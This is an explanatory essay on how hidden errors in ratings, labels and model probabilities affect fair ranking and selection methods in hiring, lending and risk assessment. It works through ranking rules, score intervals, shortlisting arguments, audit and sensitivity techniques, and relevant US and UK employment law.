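Equal-Opportunity Ranking (EOR) tolerates one kind of hidden error completely. It orders applications so that staff reach the same fraction of the qualified people in each group. If a model understates every probability in a group by the same factor c, the fraction for that group becomes

(c × sum of true probabilities in the top k) / (c × sum of true probabilities in the group)

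and c cancels. The order of the list stays exactly as it was. In the college example, the model could give every minority applicant a 5 percent chance instead of 10 percent without changing which applications the staff read first.

This case matters because a common form of label bias produces it. Suppose supervisors record a fixed share m of a group's good performers, chosen at random, as poor, and make no mistakes about poor performers. A well-fitted model then estimates each group member's probability of being a good performer as 1 − m times the true value. Liao and Naghizadeh found that equal acceptance of the qualified still holds under such errors, and their result depends on the same cancellation.

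The protection ends when the error varies within the group. For example, four applicants in group A have probabilities of 0.90, 0.65, 0.35 and 0.10 of being qualified, and four in group B, called B1 to B4, have true probabilities of 0.80, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.20. Each group is expected to have two qualified people. The staff can read four applications. In every case below, EOR selects the first two from group A, who account for 77.5 percent of that group's expected number of qualified people.

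| Model's probabilities for group B | Read from group B | Share of B's qualified people reached, according to the model | True share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | B1 and B2 | 70% | 70% |
| All halved | B1 and B2 | 70% | 70% |
| B1 listed at 0.30, the rest correct | B2 and B3 | 67% | 50% |

If the employer ranked by probability instead, halving group B's probabilities would cut its applications among the first four from two to one. EOR prevents this. But if the model underrates only B1, the group's best applicant, perhaps because of an unfamiliar degree, EOR leaves B1's application unread. The gap between the groups, calculated from the model's probabilities, is then 11 percentage points, while the true gap is 27.5. The limit that Rastogi and Joachims prove applies to the calculated gap, so it doesn't limit the true one.

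An error that subtracts a fixed amount from each person's probability does not cancel exactly either. If the model lists everyone in group B at 0.10 too low, the staff still read B1 and B2, but the two applicants' estimated share of the group's qualified people is 75 percent instead of 70. EOR also determines only which applications people read. A reader who shares the supervisors' prejudice can still reject the applicants it selects.

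### Comparing people only within groups

An employer can avoid a constant penalty by never comparing people across groups. If raters take 5 points from everyone in Ana's group, the difference between two of its members stays correct:

(merit of Ana − 5) − (merit of a colleague − 5) = merit of Ana − merit of the colleague

Salem and Gupta relied on the "group model of bias" when they applied the 37 percent rule within a single group. Salem and colleagues describe this assumption as appealing but too coarse.

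In their example, Tia and May are both Latina scholars, but only Tia comes from a low-income family. Suppose Tia scores 85 on a test and May scores 87, but the test understates Tia's merit by 8 points and May's by 3. Their merits are then 93 and 90, so the test ranks them in the wrong order. If the employer divides the group by income, Tia and May fall into different groups and can no longer be compared. Salem and colleagues also doubt that finer categories solve the problem, because people in the same category, such as Asian applicants of Chinese, Indian and Filipino origin, are unlikely to face the same amount of bias.

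Finer groups also leave fewer pairs of people to compare within each group. With two groups of equal size, about half of all pairs are in the same group. Splitting by sex, race and income, with two categories each, makes eight groups, and if these are equal in size, about one pair in eight is in the same group. Within-group rankings don't tell the employer how many people to take from each group.

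The next table summarizes whether each method still ranks or selects as it should when the employer doesn't know about the error.

| Error | Score intervals | Random draws | Equal-Opportunity Ranking | Ranking only within groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random error of known size | Yes | Yes | Yes, if probabilities are calibrated | Only with intervals added |
| Same number of points off a whole group | Only while intervals overlap | Only if the distribution allows for it | Order within the group survives, group shares drift | Yes |
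| All of a group's probabilities wrong by one factor | Only while intervals overlap | Only if the distribution allows for it | Yes | Yes |
| Error that varies within a group | Only while intervals overlap | Only if the distribution allows for it | No | No |
| Missing score, marked as missing | Yes, if the interval covers every possible score | Only if the distribution reflects why it is missing | Only if probabilities stay calibrated | No |
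| Missing entry recorded as zero | No | Only if the distribution allows for it | No | No |

The table has no separate row for rejected applicants' missing outcomes because they affect selection through the model that supplies the scores. A model trained only on the people whom managers accepted may be wrong by the same factor for everyone, but it is more likely to be wrong by different amounts for different applicants, and most of the methods fail in that case.

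### How long must an interval be?

The second column of that table suggests a remedy. If intervals protect people only while they overlap, the employer could keep them from shrinking too far by setting a minimum length. Salem and colleagues suggest such a minimum, based on how accurate the scores are, for errors that more training data doesn't reduce. Besides the effects of missing variables, these include approximation error, which arises when no model of the chosen type can represent the true relationship between applicants' features and ability.

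A minimum interval length can also protect against hidden errors. Suppose every interval has length L and the employer has so many ratings that random error has disappeared. The method then ranks Ben above Ana only if his average exceeds hers by more than L. If Ana is really better, that can happen only if their systematic errors differ by more than L. So the method never ranks a pair wrongly as long as no two candidates' systematic errors differ by more than L. For Ana and Ben, a length of 5 is enough. Her interval becomes 66.5 to 71.5 and his becomes 68.5 to 73.5. Because these overlap, the method no longer ranks her below him, although her interval still doesn't contain her merit of 74.

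A minimum interval length means the employer can rank fewer pairs of applicants. If applicants' average scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, the employer can rank 72 percent of pairs with a minimum of 5, 48 percent with a minimum of 10, and 16 percent with a minimum of 20. The minimum also blocks some comparisons between two members of Ana's own group, even though they share the same penalty and it would cancel out.

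An employer who doesn't know the true scores seems to have no way to choose L. The natural way to measure accuracy is to compare predictions with recorded outcomes. Suppose a model's predictions for Ana's group are typically within 3 points of supervisors' ratings, but the predictions and ratings are both 5 points too low. The typical error is then √(3² + 5²), or 5.8 points, but the employer sees only 3 and makes the intervals too short. Noisy ratings cause the opposite mistake. If the predictions are typically within 3 points of merit but each rating has a random error of 8 points, the predictions will appear to be off by √(3² + 8²), or 8.5 points, and the employer will make the intervals far too long.

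With accurate outcomes for a representative sample, the employer could measure the effect of missing variables directly, but the resulting intervals might be too wide to be useful. The model in the Aspiring Minds case explained about 57 percent of the variation in men's test scores. If predictions and errors follow bell curves, intervals extending one standard deviation of the error on either side of each prediction would let an employer rank only about 22 percent of pairs of men, and 95 percent intervals would let the employer rank less than 2 percent.

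An employer without true scores must therefore set the minimum by judgement or by evidence from outside the hiring records. A judgement that systematic errors differ by at most 5 points may be reasonable, but the employer cannot confirm it from the ratings.

### Two reasonable intervals, two different choices

An employer can select different people from the same ratings depending on how the intervals are built. With 100 ratings of Ana, an interval from the lowest rating to the highest would typically be about 25 points long, from 56.5 to 81.5. It contains her merit and overlaps Ben's interval, so the employer tosses a coin. The 95 percent interval for the average of the same ratings is 2 points long and puts her below Ben.

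Both intervals are defensible descriptions of the ratings, but neither measures the penalty that the raters share. The lowest-to-highest interval shows how much raters disagree, and it tends to get longer with more raters. The interval for the average shows how precisely the employer knows what a typical rater thinks. Ana does better with the longer interval only because her raters happen to be inconsistent. If each rating varied by 1 point instead of 5, that interval would miss her merit too.

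Widening an interval also has a different effect from moving it. Suppose the employer widens Ana's interval from 66.5–71.5 to 62–76 because it recognises that it knows little about her group. Her interval now overlaps those of more candidates who scored higher than she did, which helps her. But it also overlaps the interval of a candidate who averaged 61, which runs from 58.5 to 63.5. She used to rank above that candidate, and now a coin toss may decide between them. Adding 5 points to her scores would have corrected both comparisons.

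In the simulated examples of Salem and colleagues, the lower-scoring group has longer intervals, and an applicant qualifies if any part of their interval reaches a cutoff. In one example, raw scores would select two people from the higher-scoring group, and intervals add the highest-scoring applicant from the lower-scoring group. In another, raw scores would select one person from each group, and intervals add two more from the higher-scoring group, so the numbers are no longer equal. The examples show who gains from using intervals but not whether the change corrects a mistake, because they specify scores and interval lengths but not true merit.

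### Do wide intervals help the people who get them?

A hiring committee may see a wide interval as a risk and avoid the candidate, as Salem and colleagues fear. The philosopher Bovens (2016), in *Selection under Uncertainty*, argues that an employer should often include such candidates on a shortlist, because interviews allow a closer look at them before the employer decides whom to hire.

In his main example, six people apply for one job and the employer can interview three. The employer is certain that A, B and C each rate 8 out of 10. Each of D, E and F has a 20 percent chance of being a 7, a 70 percent chance of being an 8 and a 10 percent chance of being a 9, so their expected rating is 7.9. Interviews reveal everyone's true rating, and the employer hires the best person interviewed. Shortlisting A, B and C leads to an 8. Shortlisting D, E and F gives

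- a 27.1 percent chance of a 9, because at least one of the three is a 9 with probability 1 − 0.9³;
- a 0.8 percent chance of a 7, because all three are 7s with probability 0.2³;
- a 72.1 percent chance of an 8.

The expected rating of the person hired is 8.26, so the employer does better by interviewing the three candidates with the lower expected rating. A cautious employer could shortlist A, D and E, which guarantees a rating of at least 8 and still averages 8.19. The advantage shrinks if shortlisted people are likely to withdraw. If all but one were sure to withdraw, the employer should shortlist the candidates with the highest expected ratings.

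Bovens also shows that no ranking of individuals can produce the best shortlist in every case. Suppose another candidate has a 90 percent chance of being a 10 and a 10 percent chance of being a fraud who rates 0. If the shortlist has room for one more person, it should be A, who is a safe fallback. If it has room for two more, D and E are a slightly better choice than A and D. Whether A belongs on the shortlist therefore depends on the shortlist's length, and neither a score nor a score interval for A can express that dependence.

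Bovens criticises the UK's Equality Act 2010, which lets employers favour a candidate from an underrepresented group only if the other candidate is no better qualified. He thinks employers are usually less certain about candidates from these groups, for four reasons. Selectors find unfamiliar schools and careers harder to judge. Candidates who have had fewer opportunities must be judged more on promise than on achievement. Anxiety about stereotypes may lower some candidates' test results, and prejudice may lower some ratings. Bovens says he found no empirical studies showing that assessments of these candidates are more uncertain.

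He says that hidden errors of the kind that affect Ana, such as anxiety and prejudice, widen an interval if they affect only some members of a group and the employer can't tell which. If half of the people with an average of 69 have lost 5 points, their merits are 69 and 74 in equal numbers. The employer should raise its estimate to 71.5 and add a standard deviation of 2.5. If everyone in the group has lost 5 points, the estimate should rise to 74 with no extra width. An error that affects a whole group equally therefore requires a correction to the estimate, and uncertainty about individuals doesn't reveal that error.

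*Uncertainty in Hiring Does Not Justify Affirmative Action*, by Mulligan, makes three objections. The first is that the model is unrealistic. If D, E and F all turned out to be 7s, a sensible employer would go back and hire A, which raises the expected rating to 8.27. The employer then interviews D, E and F because there is nothing left to learn about A, B and C. In practice, employers are uncertain about every candidate, and interviews remove only some of that uncertainty.

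Mulligan's more damaging objection is that noise usually hurts strong candidates. An employer who trusts a signal less relies more on the group average, as in the expected-merit rule at the analyst firm. Mulligan distinguishes this noise from real variation in ability, which has the opposite effect. When ability varies more within a group, a high score is more credible, which helps the group's strong candidates. He counts unfamiliarity, anxiety and prejudice as noise, and argues that unequal opportunity either adds noise or narrows the variation in ability.

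Both effects can occur in the same firm, although Mulligan calls the two accounts incompatible. Suppose the analyst firm can shortlist either three foreign applicants who scored 75 or three domestic applicants who scored 65. Their expected merits are 59.0 and 62.8, and the remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of 9.6 points for the foreign applicants and 4.6 for the domestic ones. If interviews reveal true merit, the best of the three foreign applicants will average 67.1 and the best of the three domestic applicants 66.7, so Bovens is right that the shortlist with lower expected merit can be better. But if the domestic applicants had also scored 75, the best of them would average 75.2. Noise therefore puts a strong foreign applicant far behind a domestic applicant with the same score, as Mulligan argues, and interviews close only part of that gap.

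Mulligan's last objection is about fairness. Bovens says that A, B and C have no complaint, because the employer didn't know they were better and was trying to find the best person. Mulligan answers that if D, E and F turn out to be 7s and the employer must hire one of them, it does know that A, B and C were better. He adds that people object to police stops based on a racial group's average crime rate, and asks why decisions based on how much a group varies should be more acceptable. Letting the employer return to the original pool answers the complaint about A, B and C. The comparison with police stops is harder to dismiss, and it applies to any method that sets interval lengths by race or sex.

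Both philosophers' calculations depend on how accurately the interview scores candidates. Suppose the interviewers mark D, E and F down by 2 points. A true 9 then looks like a 7, the employer hires one of the 8s instead, and the advantage of 0.27 points disappears. A wide interval helps a candidate when it leads to a closer assessment by someone who doesn't make the same error.

### Withholding or flagging uncertain predictions

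Organisations that use models to advise human decision-makers face a similar choice when a prediction is uncertain. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares two policies under UK law, using consumer credit and predictions of reoffending as examples. Under "selective abstention", the system withholds the uncertain prediction and a person decides unaided. Under "selective friction", the person sees the prediction with a yellow flag warning that it is uncertain.

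They measure uncertainty by entropy. If a model gives an applicant a probability p of repaying a loan, the entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This equals 0 when the model is certain and 1 when p is 50 percent. A lender that sets the threshold at 0.9 would withhold or flag every prediction between about 32 and 68 percent.

The system calculates entropy from the model's own probabilities, so a hidden error can both create flags and remove them. Suppose a lender's records wrongly list a random 40 percent of the good borrowers in one group as defaulters. An applicant from that group with a 90 percent chance of repaying appears to have a 54 percent chance, so the system flags the case. The flag may help if the loan officer has better information. An applicant with a 50 percent chance appears to have a 30 percent chance. The entropy of that prediction is 0.88, which is too low to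 trigger a flag. The loan officer therefore sees an apparently reliable prediction of default, even though the applicant's outcome is as uncertain as possible.

Sargeant and colleagues assume that the model is calibrated for the population as a whole but not necessarily within each group. They expect underrepresented groups to receive more uncertain predictions, often because their credit histories are thin or incomplete. If a lender withheld uncertain predictions, most applicants would still get a decision informed by the model, while members of these groups would more often wait longer and depend on an individual loan officer's judgement. Withholding the predictions would also discard whatever information they contained.

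Flagging avoids the separate procedure, but its effects depend on how people respond. A loan officer may accept an uncertain refusal without thinking, or may overrule a wrong refusal and grant the loan. Sargeant and colleagues worry most that a flag will cast doubt on a prediction that favours the applicant, and that the officer will then refuse the loan out of prejudice or caution. They cite research in which most human overrides were no better than random or favoured people who already had an advantage. A few decision-makers improved on the model, but nobody has found a reliable way to identify them in advance.

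Under the Equality Act, a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Sargeant and colleagues conclude that flagging is easier to defend than withholding, since it restricts less and keeps the prediction available. They regard whether it leads to better decisions as an open empirical question. A lender would also find an entropy threshold harder to justify if the extra uncertainty came from poor calibration that the lender could have corrected.

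The law can require public bodies to look for errors that nobody has yet found. In 2020, the Court of Appeal held, without requiring proof of bias, that South Wales Police had breached its equality duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex.

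## What can reveal or limit the errors that the data hide?

If an error cannot be detected in an organisation's own records, the organisation cannot use those records alone to meet a duty like that of South Wales Police. Accepting at random some applicants who would otherwise be rejected would supply missing outcomes, and a second outcome measure, such as the health records in the hospital study, can expose a faulty label. Both methods give strong evidence, but many employers can use neither. Their other options range from experiments, which also produce new evidence, to assumptions, which do not.

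### Changing only the name

Braun and colleagues ran a correspondence experiment, in which researchers send employers fictitious applications. Because the names are assigned at random, a consistent gap in callbacks must come from how employers respond to the names.

The economists Bertrand and Mullainathan published the best-known study of this kind in 2004, using 4,870 résumés. Those with White-sounding names received callbacks 9.65 percent of the time, and those with Black-sounding names 6.45 percent. Zhang, Ying and Miao (2026) reanalysed the data in *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness* and gave a 95 percent interval of 1.7 to 4.7 percentage points for the gap.

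An employer can run a similar experiment on its own raters. Suppose Ana's employer prepares 100 pairs of identical applications, puts a name typical of her group on one application in each pair, and sends the two copies to different raters. The random error in one rating has a standard deviation of 5 points, so the average difference between paired ratings has a margin of error of about 1.4 points. The experiment would expose the 5-point penalty that no number of ordinary ratings could reveal, and the employer could then add the points back.

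The method detects only bias that the name triggers. If the idioms in the analyst test have already lowered an applicant's score by 8 points, both copies of her application show the same lowered score, so the experiment does not detect the error.

### Recovering the decision an applicant deserved

A gap in callbacks doesn't show which applicants should have been called. Zhang and colleagues try to work this out from the same data. They define the "desert decision" as the decision a person deserves given their actions, efforts or abilities. Nobody observes it, so they rely on three assumptions:

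- Among people with the same job-relevant characteristics, the deserved decision does not depend on race.
- Employers never call back an undeserving applicant with a Black-sounding name and never turn down a deserving one with a White-sounding name.
- Some recorded feature makes applicants more deserving without changing how the bias works. Here that feature is résumé quality, which Bertrand and Mullainathan had set to high or low.

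Let τ be the share of applicants who deserve a callback, α the share of deserving Black-named applicants whom employers turn down, and β the share of undeserving White-named applicants whom they call back. Then

callback rate for Black names = τ × (1 − α)

callback rate for White names = τ + β × (1 − τ)

The value of τ differs between high-quality and low-quality résumés, but α and β do not. The two levels of quality therefore give four equations with four unknowns. Take these invented callback rates:

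| Résumé quality | Black names | White names |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 15% | 28% |
| High | 30% | 46% |

The callback rate for Black-named applicants doubles from low to high quality, so the share of deserving applicants must double too. The share of White-named applicants without a callback falls by a quarter, from 72 to 54 percent, so the share of undeserving applicants must also fall by a quarter. Both conditions hold only if 20 percent of low-quality and 40 percent of high-quality applicants deserve a callback. Employers therefore turn down 25 percent of deserving Black-named applicants and call back 10 percent of undeserving White-named ones.

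The answer changes if the bias depends on résumé quality. Suppose employers turn down 45 percent of deserving Black-named applicants with low-quality résumés and 34 percent of those with high-quality ones. The same four callback rates then imply that 27 percent of applicants with low-quality résumés and 45 percent of those with high-quality ones deserve a callback, and that employers call back only 1 percent of undeserving White-named applicants.

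Zhang and colleagues defend the assumption about quality by pointing out that employers never saw the "high" or "low" label. This defence is not fully convincing, because a high-quality résumé can make someone more deserving only through something written on it, which employers could also read. The assumptions have some testable consequences. For example, they imply that White names get at least as many callbacks as Black names at each level of quality. Data that break this rule would refute the assumptions, though passing the test would not prove them.

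Zhang and colleagues estimate that 1.6 percent of decisions in the real data differed from the deserved ones, nearly all because of discrimination against Black names. The estimated α was close to zero for most résumés, but about 60 percent for a cluster of 100 to 200 résumés, almost all sent for sales representative jobs.

In their simulations, the 95 percent intervals for the amount of unfairness contained the right answer about 95 percent of the time when all three assumptions were true. When the errors that the second assumption rules out each occurred 10 percent of the time, the intervals contained the right answer 85 percent of the time with 2,000 people. With 4,000 people the figure was 84 percent, so more data did not help, as with Ana's ratings.

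### Checking whether a score predicts the wrong thing

Some models learn to predict something their makers never intended. St George's Medical School withdrew an admissions algorithm that had learned, from past decisions, to screen out women and racial minorities. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes a test for this problem. A score has discriminant validity if it predicts its intended outcomes better than it predicts outcomes it should not, such as race or gender. The test needs only one or more acceptable stand-ins for merit, not a measure of merit itself.

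1. Using part of the data, the analyst converts the score into a separate probability for each outcome, such as earning good grades, passing the bar exam or being white.
2. For each person in the rest of the data, the analyst calculates a loss for each outcome, which is larger the less probability the score gave to what actually happened.
3. The analyst ranks the outcomes for each person from best to worst predicted and averages the rank of the forbidden one.
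4. The analyst shuffles the losses among the outcomes many times. The score passes if the forbidden outcome ranks clearly worse than it does after shuffling.

Passing the test is evidence that the score does not mainly track the forbidden outcome, but failing it is inconclusive because the sample may have been too small.

Coston tried the test on a model that used admission-test scores and college grades to predict law students' first-year grades. The model passed for gender, which was the worst-predicted outcome for 46 percent of students and the best-predicted for 2 percent. It did not pass for race, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91 percent. A second model, trained to hide race, did not pass either.

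The 91 percent figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because 93 percent of the students were white. Someone who knew only that would give every student a 93 percent chance of being white, for a loss of 0.07 on each white student. They could give only a 50 percent chance of above-median grades, for a loss of 0.69 on each student. A score of random numbers would therefore appear to predict race better than it predicts first-year grades for 93 percent of students. Coston recalibrates the scores to keep such differences in frequency from distorting the comparison, but the losses still depend on them.

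Another of Coston's results supports the concern about race more strongly because it doesn't depend on how common each outcome is. The model scored a random white student above a random non-white student 89 percent of the time. The corresponding figure was 76 percent for students who passed the bar exam compared with those who failed, and only 63 percent for students with above-median first-year grades compared with those with below-median grades.

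A seriously biased score can also pass. Coston notes that a model might predict arrests better than it predicts race even if arrests are a poor measure of crime. At the analyst firm, the test with the 8-point penalty would score a random domestic applicant above a random foreign one only 63 percent of the time. It would separate good performers from poor ones much more reliably, so it would probably pass despite the penalty.

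### How large must an error be to change the conclusion?

In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst calculates how far a conclusion changes as an assumed error grows, without trying to find the hidden error itself. The analyst then asks whether an error large enough to overturn the conclusion is plausible.

Suppose a firm checks its hiring model on 100 foreign employees. Supervisors rated 40 of them as good performers, and the model would have recommended 30 of those 40, or 75 percent. For domestic employees, whose ratings the firm trusts, the figure is 80 percent. If supervisors also wrongly rated h good foreign performers as poor, the true figure for foreign employees lies between

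30 / (40 + h) and (30 + h) / (40 + h)

The lower end applies if the model would have rejected all of the overlooked performers, and the upper end if it would have recommended all of them. With 5 overlooked performers, the range is 67 to 78 percent. With 10, it is 60 to 80 percent. The gap between the groups can therefore disappear only if supervisors overlooked at least 10 of 50 good foreign performers, but with 10 overlooked, the true gap could also be as large as 20 points.

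In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) apply this reasoning to tools that predict reoffending. Such tools learn from arrest records, which miss some crimes. To keep the analysis simple, the researchers assume that arrest records include every Black reoffender but miss some White ones, and vary the number missed.

The COMPAS scores appear equally well calibrated for Black and White defendants when reoffending is measured by arrests. Fogliato and colleagues find that calibration could fail if 4 percent of White defendants had reoffended without being caught, depending on those defendants' scores. At about 7 percent, it might fail whatever their scores were. With a different statistical test, 20 uncaught reoffenders at a single score level would be enough for it to fail.

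A tool that the researchers built from Pennsylvania sentencing records seemed to have the opposite problem, overestimating the risk of White offenders. That finding could disappear if 1,001 of the 31,607 White offenders had reoffended without being caught. Arrests would then have missed 6.9 percent of White reoffenders, so a gap of about 7 percentage points between the groups' chances of arrest could explain the apparent bias.

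COMPAS also wrongly labels a larger share of Black than White non-reoffenders as high risk, and some people attribute this to different rates of reoffending. The reoffending rates would be equal if 12 percent of White defendants had reoffended without being caught. But Fogliato and colleagues show that, for most ways those defendants could be distributed across the risk scores, the gaps in error rates would then be larger than the recorded gaps.

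Whether a 7-point gap is plausible depends on the crime. Fogliato and colleagues cite surveys in which White people were at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, although Black people were more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences. For violent crime, the limited evidence suggests that unequal policing is not a major factor in arrests. The same calculation is therefore a stronger reason to doubt a tool that predicts drug arrests than one that predicts arrests for violence.

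*The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to several errors at once. The analyst draws a diagram of how an error arises and sets a limit on its size. A program then searches for the most and least fair situations that fit both the data and the limit. The researchers examined 14 standard datasets from fairness research for three problems: labels that stand in for the real outcome, people missing from the data, and outcomes that the organisation itself influences. For example, the interest rate a bank sets affects whether borrowers repay. Every dataset had at least one problem, and about 60 percent had all three.

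Their main results rank fairness measures by how well they hold up:

| Fairness measure | What it compares between groups | How well it holds up |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Selection rates | Best |
| Equal false positive or false negative rates | Errors among the unqualified or among the qualified | Less well |
| Equalized odds | The larger of those two gaps | Worse than either alone |
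| Predictive parity | Success rates among people with the same prediction | Worst |

Demographic parity does best because selection rates don't depend on labels.

In a census dataset, Fawkes and colleagues allowed 5 percent of labels to be wrong and 5 percent of the population to be missing. The upper bound on unfairness, measured by equalized odds, rose to its maximum, so the audit could no longer rule out any level of unfairness. Small error rates can have this effect because the errors may all fall on one small group. Among 1,000 applicants, for example, 100 might be foreign, and 40 of those might be qualified. If 5 percent of all labels were wrong, that would be 50 errors, enough to mislabel every qualified foreign applicant.

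These bounds describe the worst case, and a further assumption can narrow them greatly, such as Liao and Naghizadeh's assumption that supervisors overlook good performers at random. But Fawkes and colleagues warn that such an assumption gives a false sense of security if it is unrealistic, and they advise analysts to first calculate the bounds without it.

### Borrowing evidence from elsewhere

Outside research may reveal an error that an employer's own data cannot. Goldberg and colleagues give the example of a research funder that has too few reviews to measure prejudice against junior researchers or highly original ideas. Controlled experiments elsewhere may have established roughly how large that prejudice is, and the funder can use this estimate when setting the intervals it gives to MERIT.

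Using outside evidence is the best reply to the 2022 concession, because an employer need not rely only on its own data. The evidence doesn't have to be precise. If experiments at similar firms show that raters underrate people in Ana's group by 3 to 7 points, her employer can add 3 points to the lower end of her interval and 7 to the upper end.

| Ratings each | Ana's interval | Ben's interval | Result |
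|---|---|---|---|
| 100, no outside evidence | 68.0 to 70.0 | 70.0 to 72.0 | Ben ranks first |
| 100, penalty of 3 to 7 points | 71.0 to 77.0 | 70.0 to 72.0 | Coin toss |
| 400, penalty of 3 to 7 points | 71.5 to 76.5 | 70.5 to 71.5 | Ana ranks first, narrowly |

With the outside evidence, more ratings help the better candidate instead of ruining her chances. If the experiments had shown only that the penalty was between 0 and 7 points, her interval would overlap Ben's however many ratings the employer collected, and her chance would stay at 50 percent.

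The reply depends on how well the experiments match the employer. In the analysis by Zhang and colleagues, discrimination was concentrated in sales jobs, so an average correction would be too small there and too large elsewhere. The direction of the bias can also change, as it did between the 2023 language model that favoured men and most of its successors. The usual evidence is also in the wrong units, because an employer can't tell from a callback gap of 3.2 percentage points how many points to add to a rating.

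Some outside evidence shows a difference between groups without showing how much of it is error. Salem and colleagues suggest consulting social science research on the metrics an employer uses, and they cite a study in which SAT scores differed by about 200 points between schools with different levels of economic need. Part of that difference may come from a flaw in the test, and part from worse teaching. An employer who added 200 points to some applicants' scores would be treating the whole difference as a flaw in the test.

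### Reserving a place

An employer with no evidence about the size of a bias can still act on an assumption about it. Since 2002, the National Football League's Rooney Rule has required teams to interview at least one minority candidate for a head-coaching job. Critics worry that such a rule pushes out stronger candidates. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, work out when such a rule raises the quality of the shortlist.

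In their model, there are α minority applicants for every majority applicant. Everyone's potential comes from the same distribution, in which the chance of having a potential of at least t is

t^−(1 + δ)

A small δ means that a few people are far better than everyone else, as with scientists' citations or musicians' sales. The committee judges majority applicants correctly but divides each minority applicant's potential by β. It then shortlists the applicants who look best. If none of them is from the minority, the rule requires the committee to replace the lowest-ranked finalist with the best minority applicant.

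Kleinberg and Raghavan derive an exact condition for the rule to raise the finalists' expected total potential. For a shortlist of two, a large pool and δ = 1, their formula gives these results:

| Minority applicants per majority applicant | The rule helps if the committee divides their potential by more than |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 1.85 |
| 1/2 | about 2.9 |
| 1/4 or fewer | It never helps |

The last row follows from a limit in the formula. However strong the bias, the rule can help only if

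α^(1/(1 + δ)) × (1 + δ)/δ > 1

When there are few minority applicants, the best of them is on average weaker than the second-best majority applicant, because the majority pool is larger. Kleinberg and Raghavan also prove that if the rule helps with a shortlist of a given length, it also helps with a shortlist one place longer.

The rule's benefit depends on the two groups having the same distribution of potential, which the committee cannot check from its own evaluations. Suppose the groups are equally large and minority applicants appear in those evaluations to have half the potential of majority applicants. The finalist whom the rule brings in is on average 4.5 percent better than the one who loses the place if the whole difference is bias, but 48 percent worse if the whole difference is real.

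Kleinberg and Raghavan also show how to estimate β from a history of hiring decisions. The estimate is 1, meaning no bias, when the firm has hired minority applicants as often as random selection would. A shortfall counts as bias because the model assumes that the groups do not differ in potential. The model also leaves out random noise and assumes that the committee undervalues every minority applicant by the same factor, so it cannot represent the difference between Tia and May.

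### Trusting the scores or assuming equal groups

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) argue in *On the (im)possibility of fairness* that nearly every fairness method depends on an assumption of this kind, usually unstated. They distinguish between the qualities a decision should depend on, the recorded measurements of those qualities, and the decision itself. No dataset shows how the qualities relate to the measurements, so a designer must assume a relationship, which they call a "worldview".

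Under the worldview "what you see is what you get", measurements closely match people's true qualities. Under "we're all equal", groups have similar true qualities, so a gap in their measurements must come from how society or the test treats them. Friedler and colleagues show that guaranteeing similar decisions for people of similar merit requires trusting the measurements, while guaranteeing that a decision does not discriminate between groups requires assuming that the groups are equal.

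The methods described earlier can be sorted this way. The rescaling formula in the poset approach relies on the recorded "true scores" being accurate. Emelianov and colleagues' proof that equal hiring rates improve quality assumes that the groups are equally good.

In the earlier example, where group A averages 70 and group B averages 65, trusting the scores means assuming a penalty of zero, and treating the groups as equal means assuming a penalty of 5 points. An employer can also assume a penalty between the two. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) interprets Friedler and colleagues as asking how far each worldview is true, which would allow a penalty of 2 or 3 points. The penalty might also exceed 5 points, in which case both worldviews are wrong.

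Evidence can show that an employer should not trust its scores, for example if its raters mark identical applications differently. The assumption that the groups are equal is harder to test, and it must hold among the applicants, not just in the population. If women expect a firm to treat them badly, perhaps only the strongest will apply, and the female applicants will then be better on average than the male ones. Even if the groups are equal, correcting a group's average score does not remove errors that vary within the group.

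### What US law asks of an employer who corrects for error

An employer in the United States also needs a legal basis for a correction. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act prohibits disparate treatment, which is the intentional use of race, sex or another protected characteristic in an employment decision. It also prohibits disparate impact, in which a neutral practice harms a protected group disproportionately without sufficient justification. Salem and colleagues describe the resulting dilemma, in which an employer may be sued either for leaving a biased test alone or for correcting it.

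New Haven faced this dilemma in *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the firefighters' exam case. The city had spent $100,000 on experts to design the exams. On the lieutenants' exam, 58 percent of White candidates passed, compared with 32 percent of Black and 20 percent of Hispanic candidates. The Supreme Court ruled that discarding the results for fear of a disparate-impact lawsuit was disparate treatment, because the gap in pass rates alone did not give the city a "strong basis in evidence" that it would have lost such a lawsuit.

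This standard is hard to meet for a hidden error. Test scores alone cannot show whether a gap between groups reflects bias, and assuming that the groups are equal is not evidence. An experiment on the employer's own raters or a second measure of job performance would be much more persuasive.

Salem and colleagues argue that an employer has more freedom while designing a screening system, before anyone has a result to lose. In New Haven, candidates had already studied for an exam and passed it when the city discarded the results. Salem and colleagues note that the Court did not question efforts to make a test fair in advance.

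Courts have also accepted departures from strict ranking other than banding. In *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), a man scored 75 in an interview and a woman scored 73, both above the minimum of 70. The agency promoted the woman, and the Supreme Court allowed it because her sex was only one of many factors in the decision.

Neither case helps much with a hidden error. Bands stay centred on the recorded scores, so they cannot correct a penalty that affects one group. Moving the interval for a whole group is legally riskier. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from adjusting employment test scores or using different cutoffs on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. This looks like a serious obstacle to adding 8 points to every foreign applicant's score or rescaling women's scores separately from men's. Redesigning the test to remove the idioms would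 avoid this legal problem.

Salem and colleagues described the law as of 2022 and warned that enforcement could change with the administration. In 2023 the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. An executive order cannot repeal Title VII, which also lets applicants bring their own lawsuits against employers.

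Even a lawful correction may have to end. Salem and colleagues explain that an employer may use such a plan to attain a balanced workforce but not to maintain one. They leave open how an employer would detect that bias no longer affects its data. If the raters stopped taking 5 points from Ana's group, the employer could not tell from the ratings alone whether the raters had become fairer or the applicants better.
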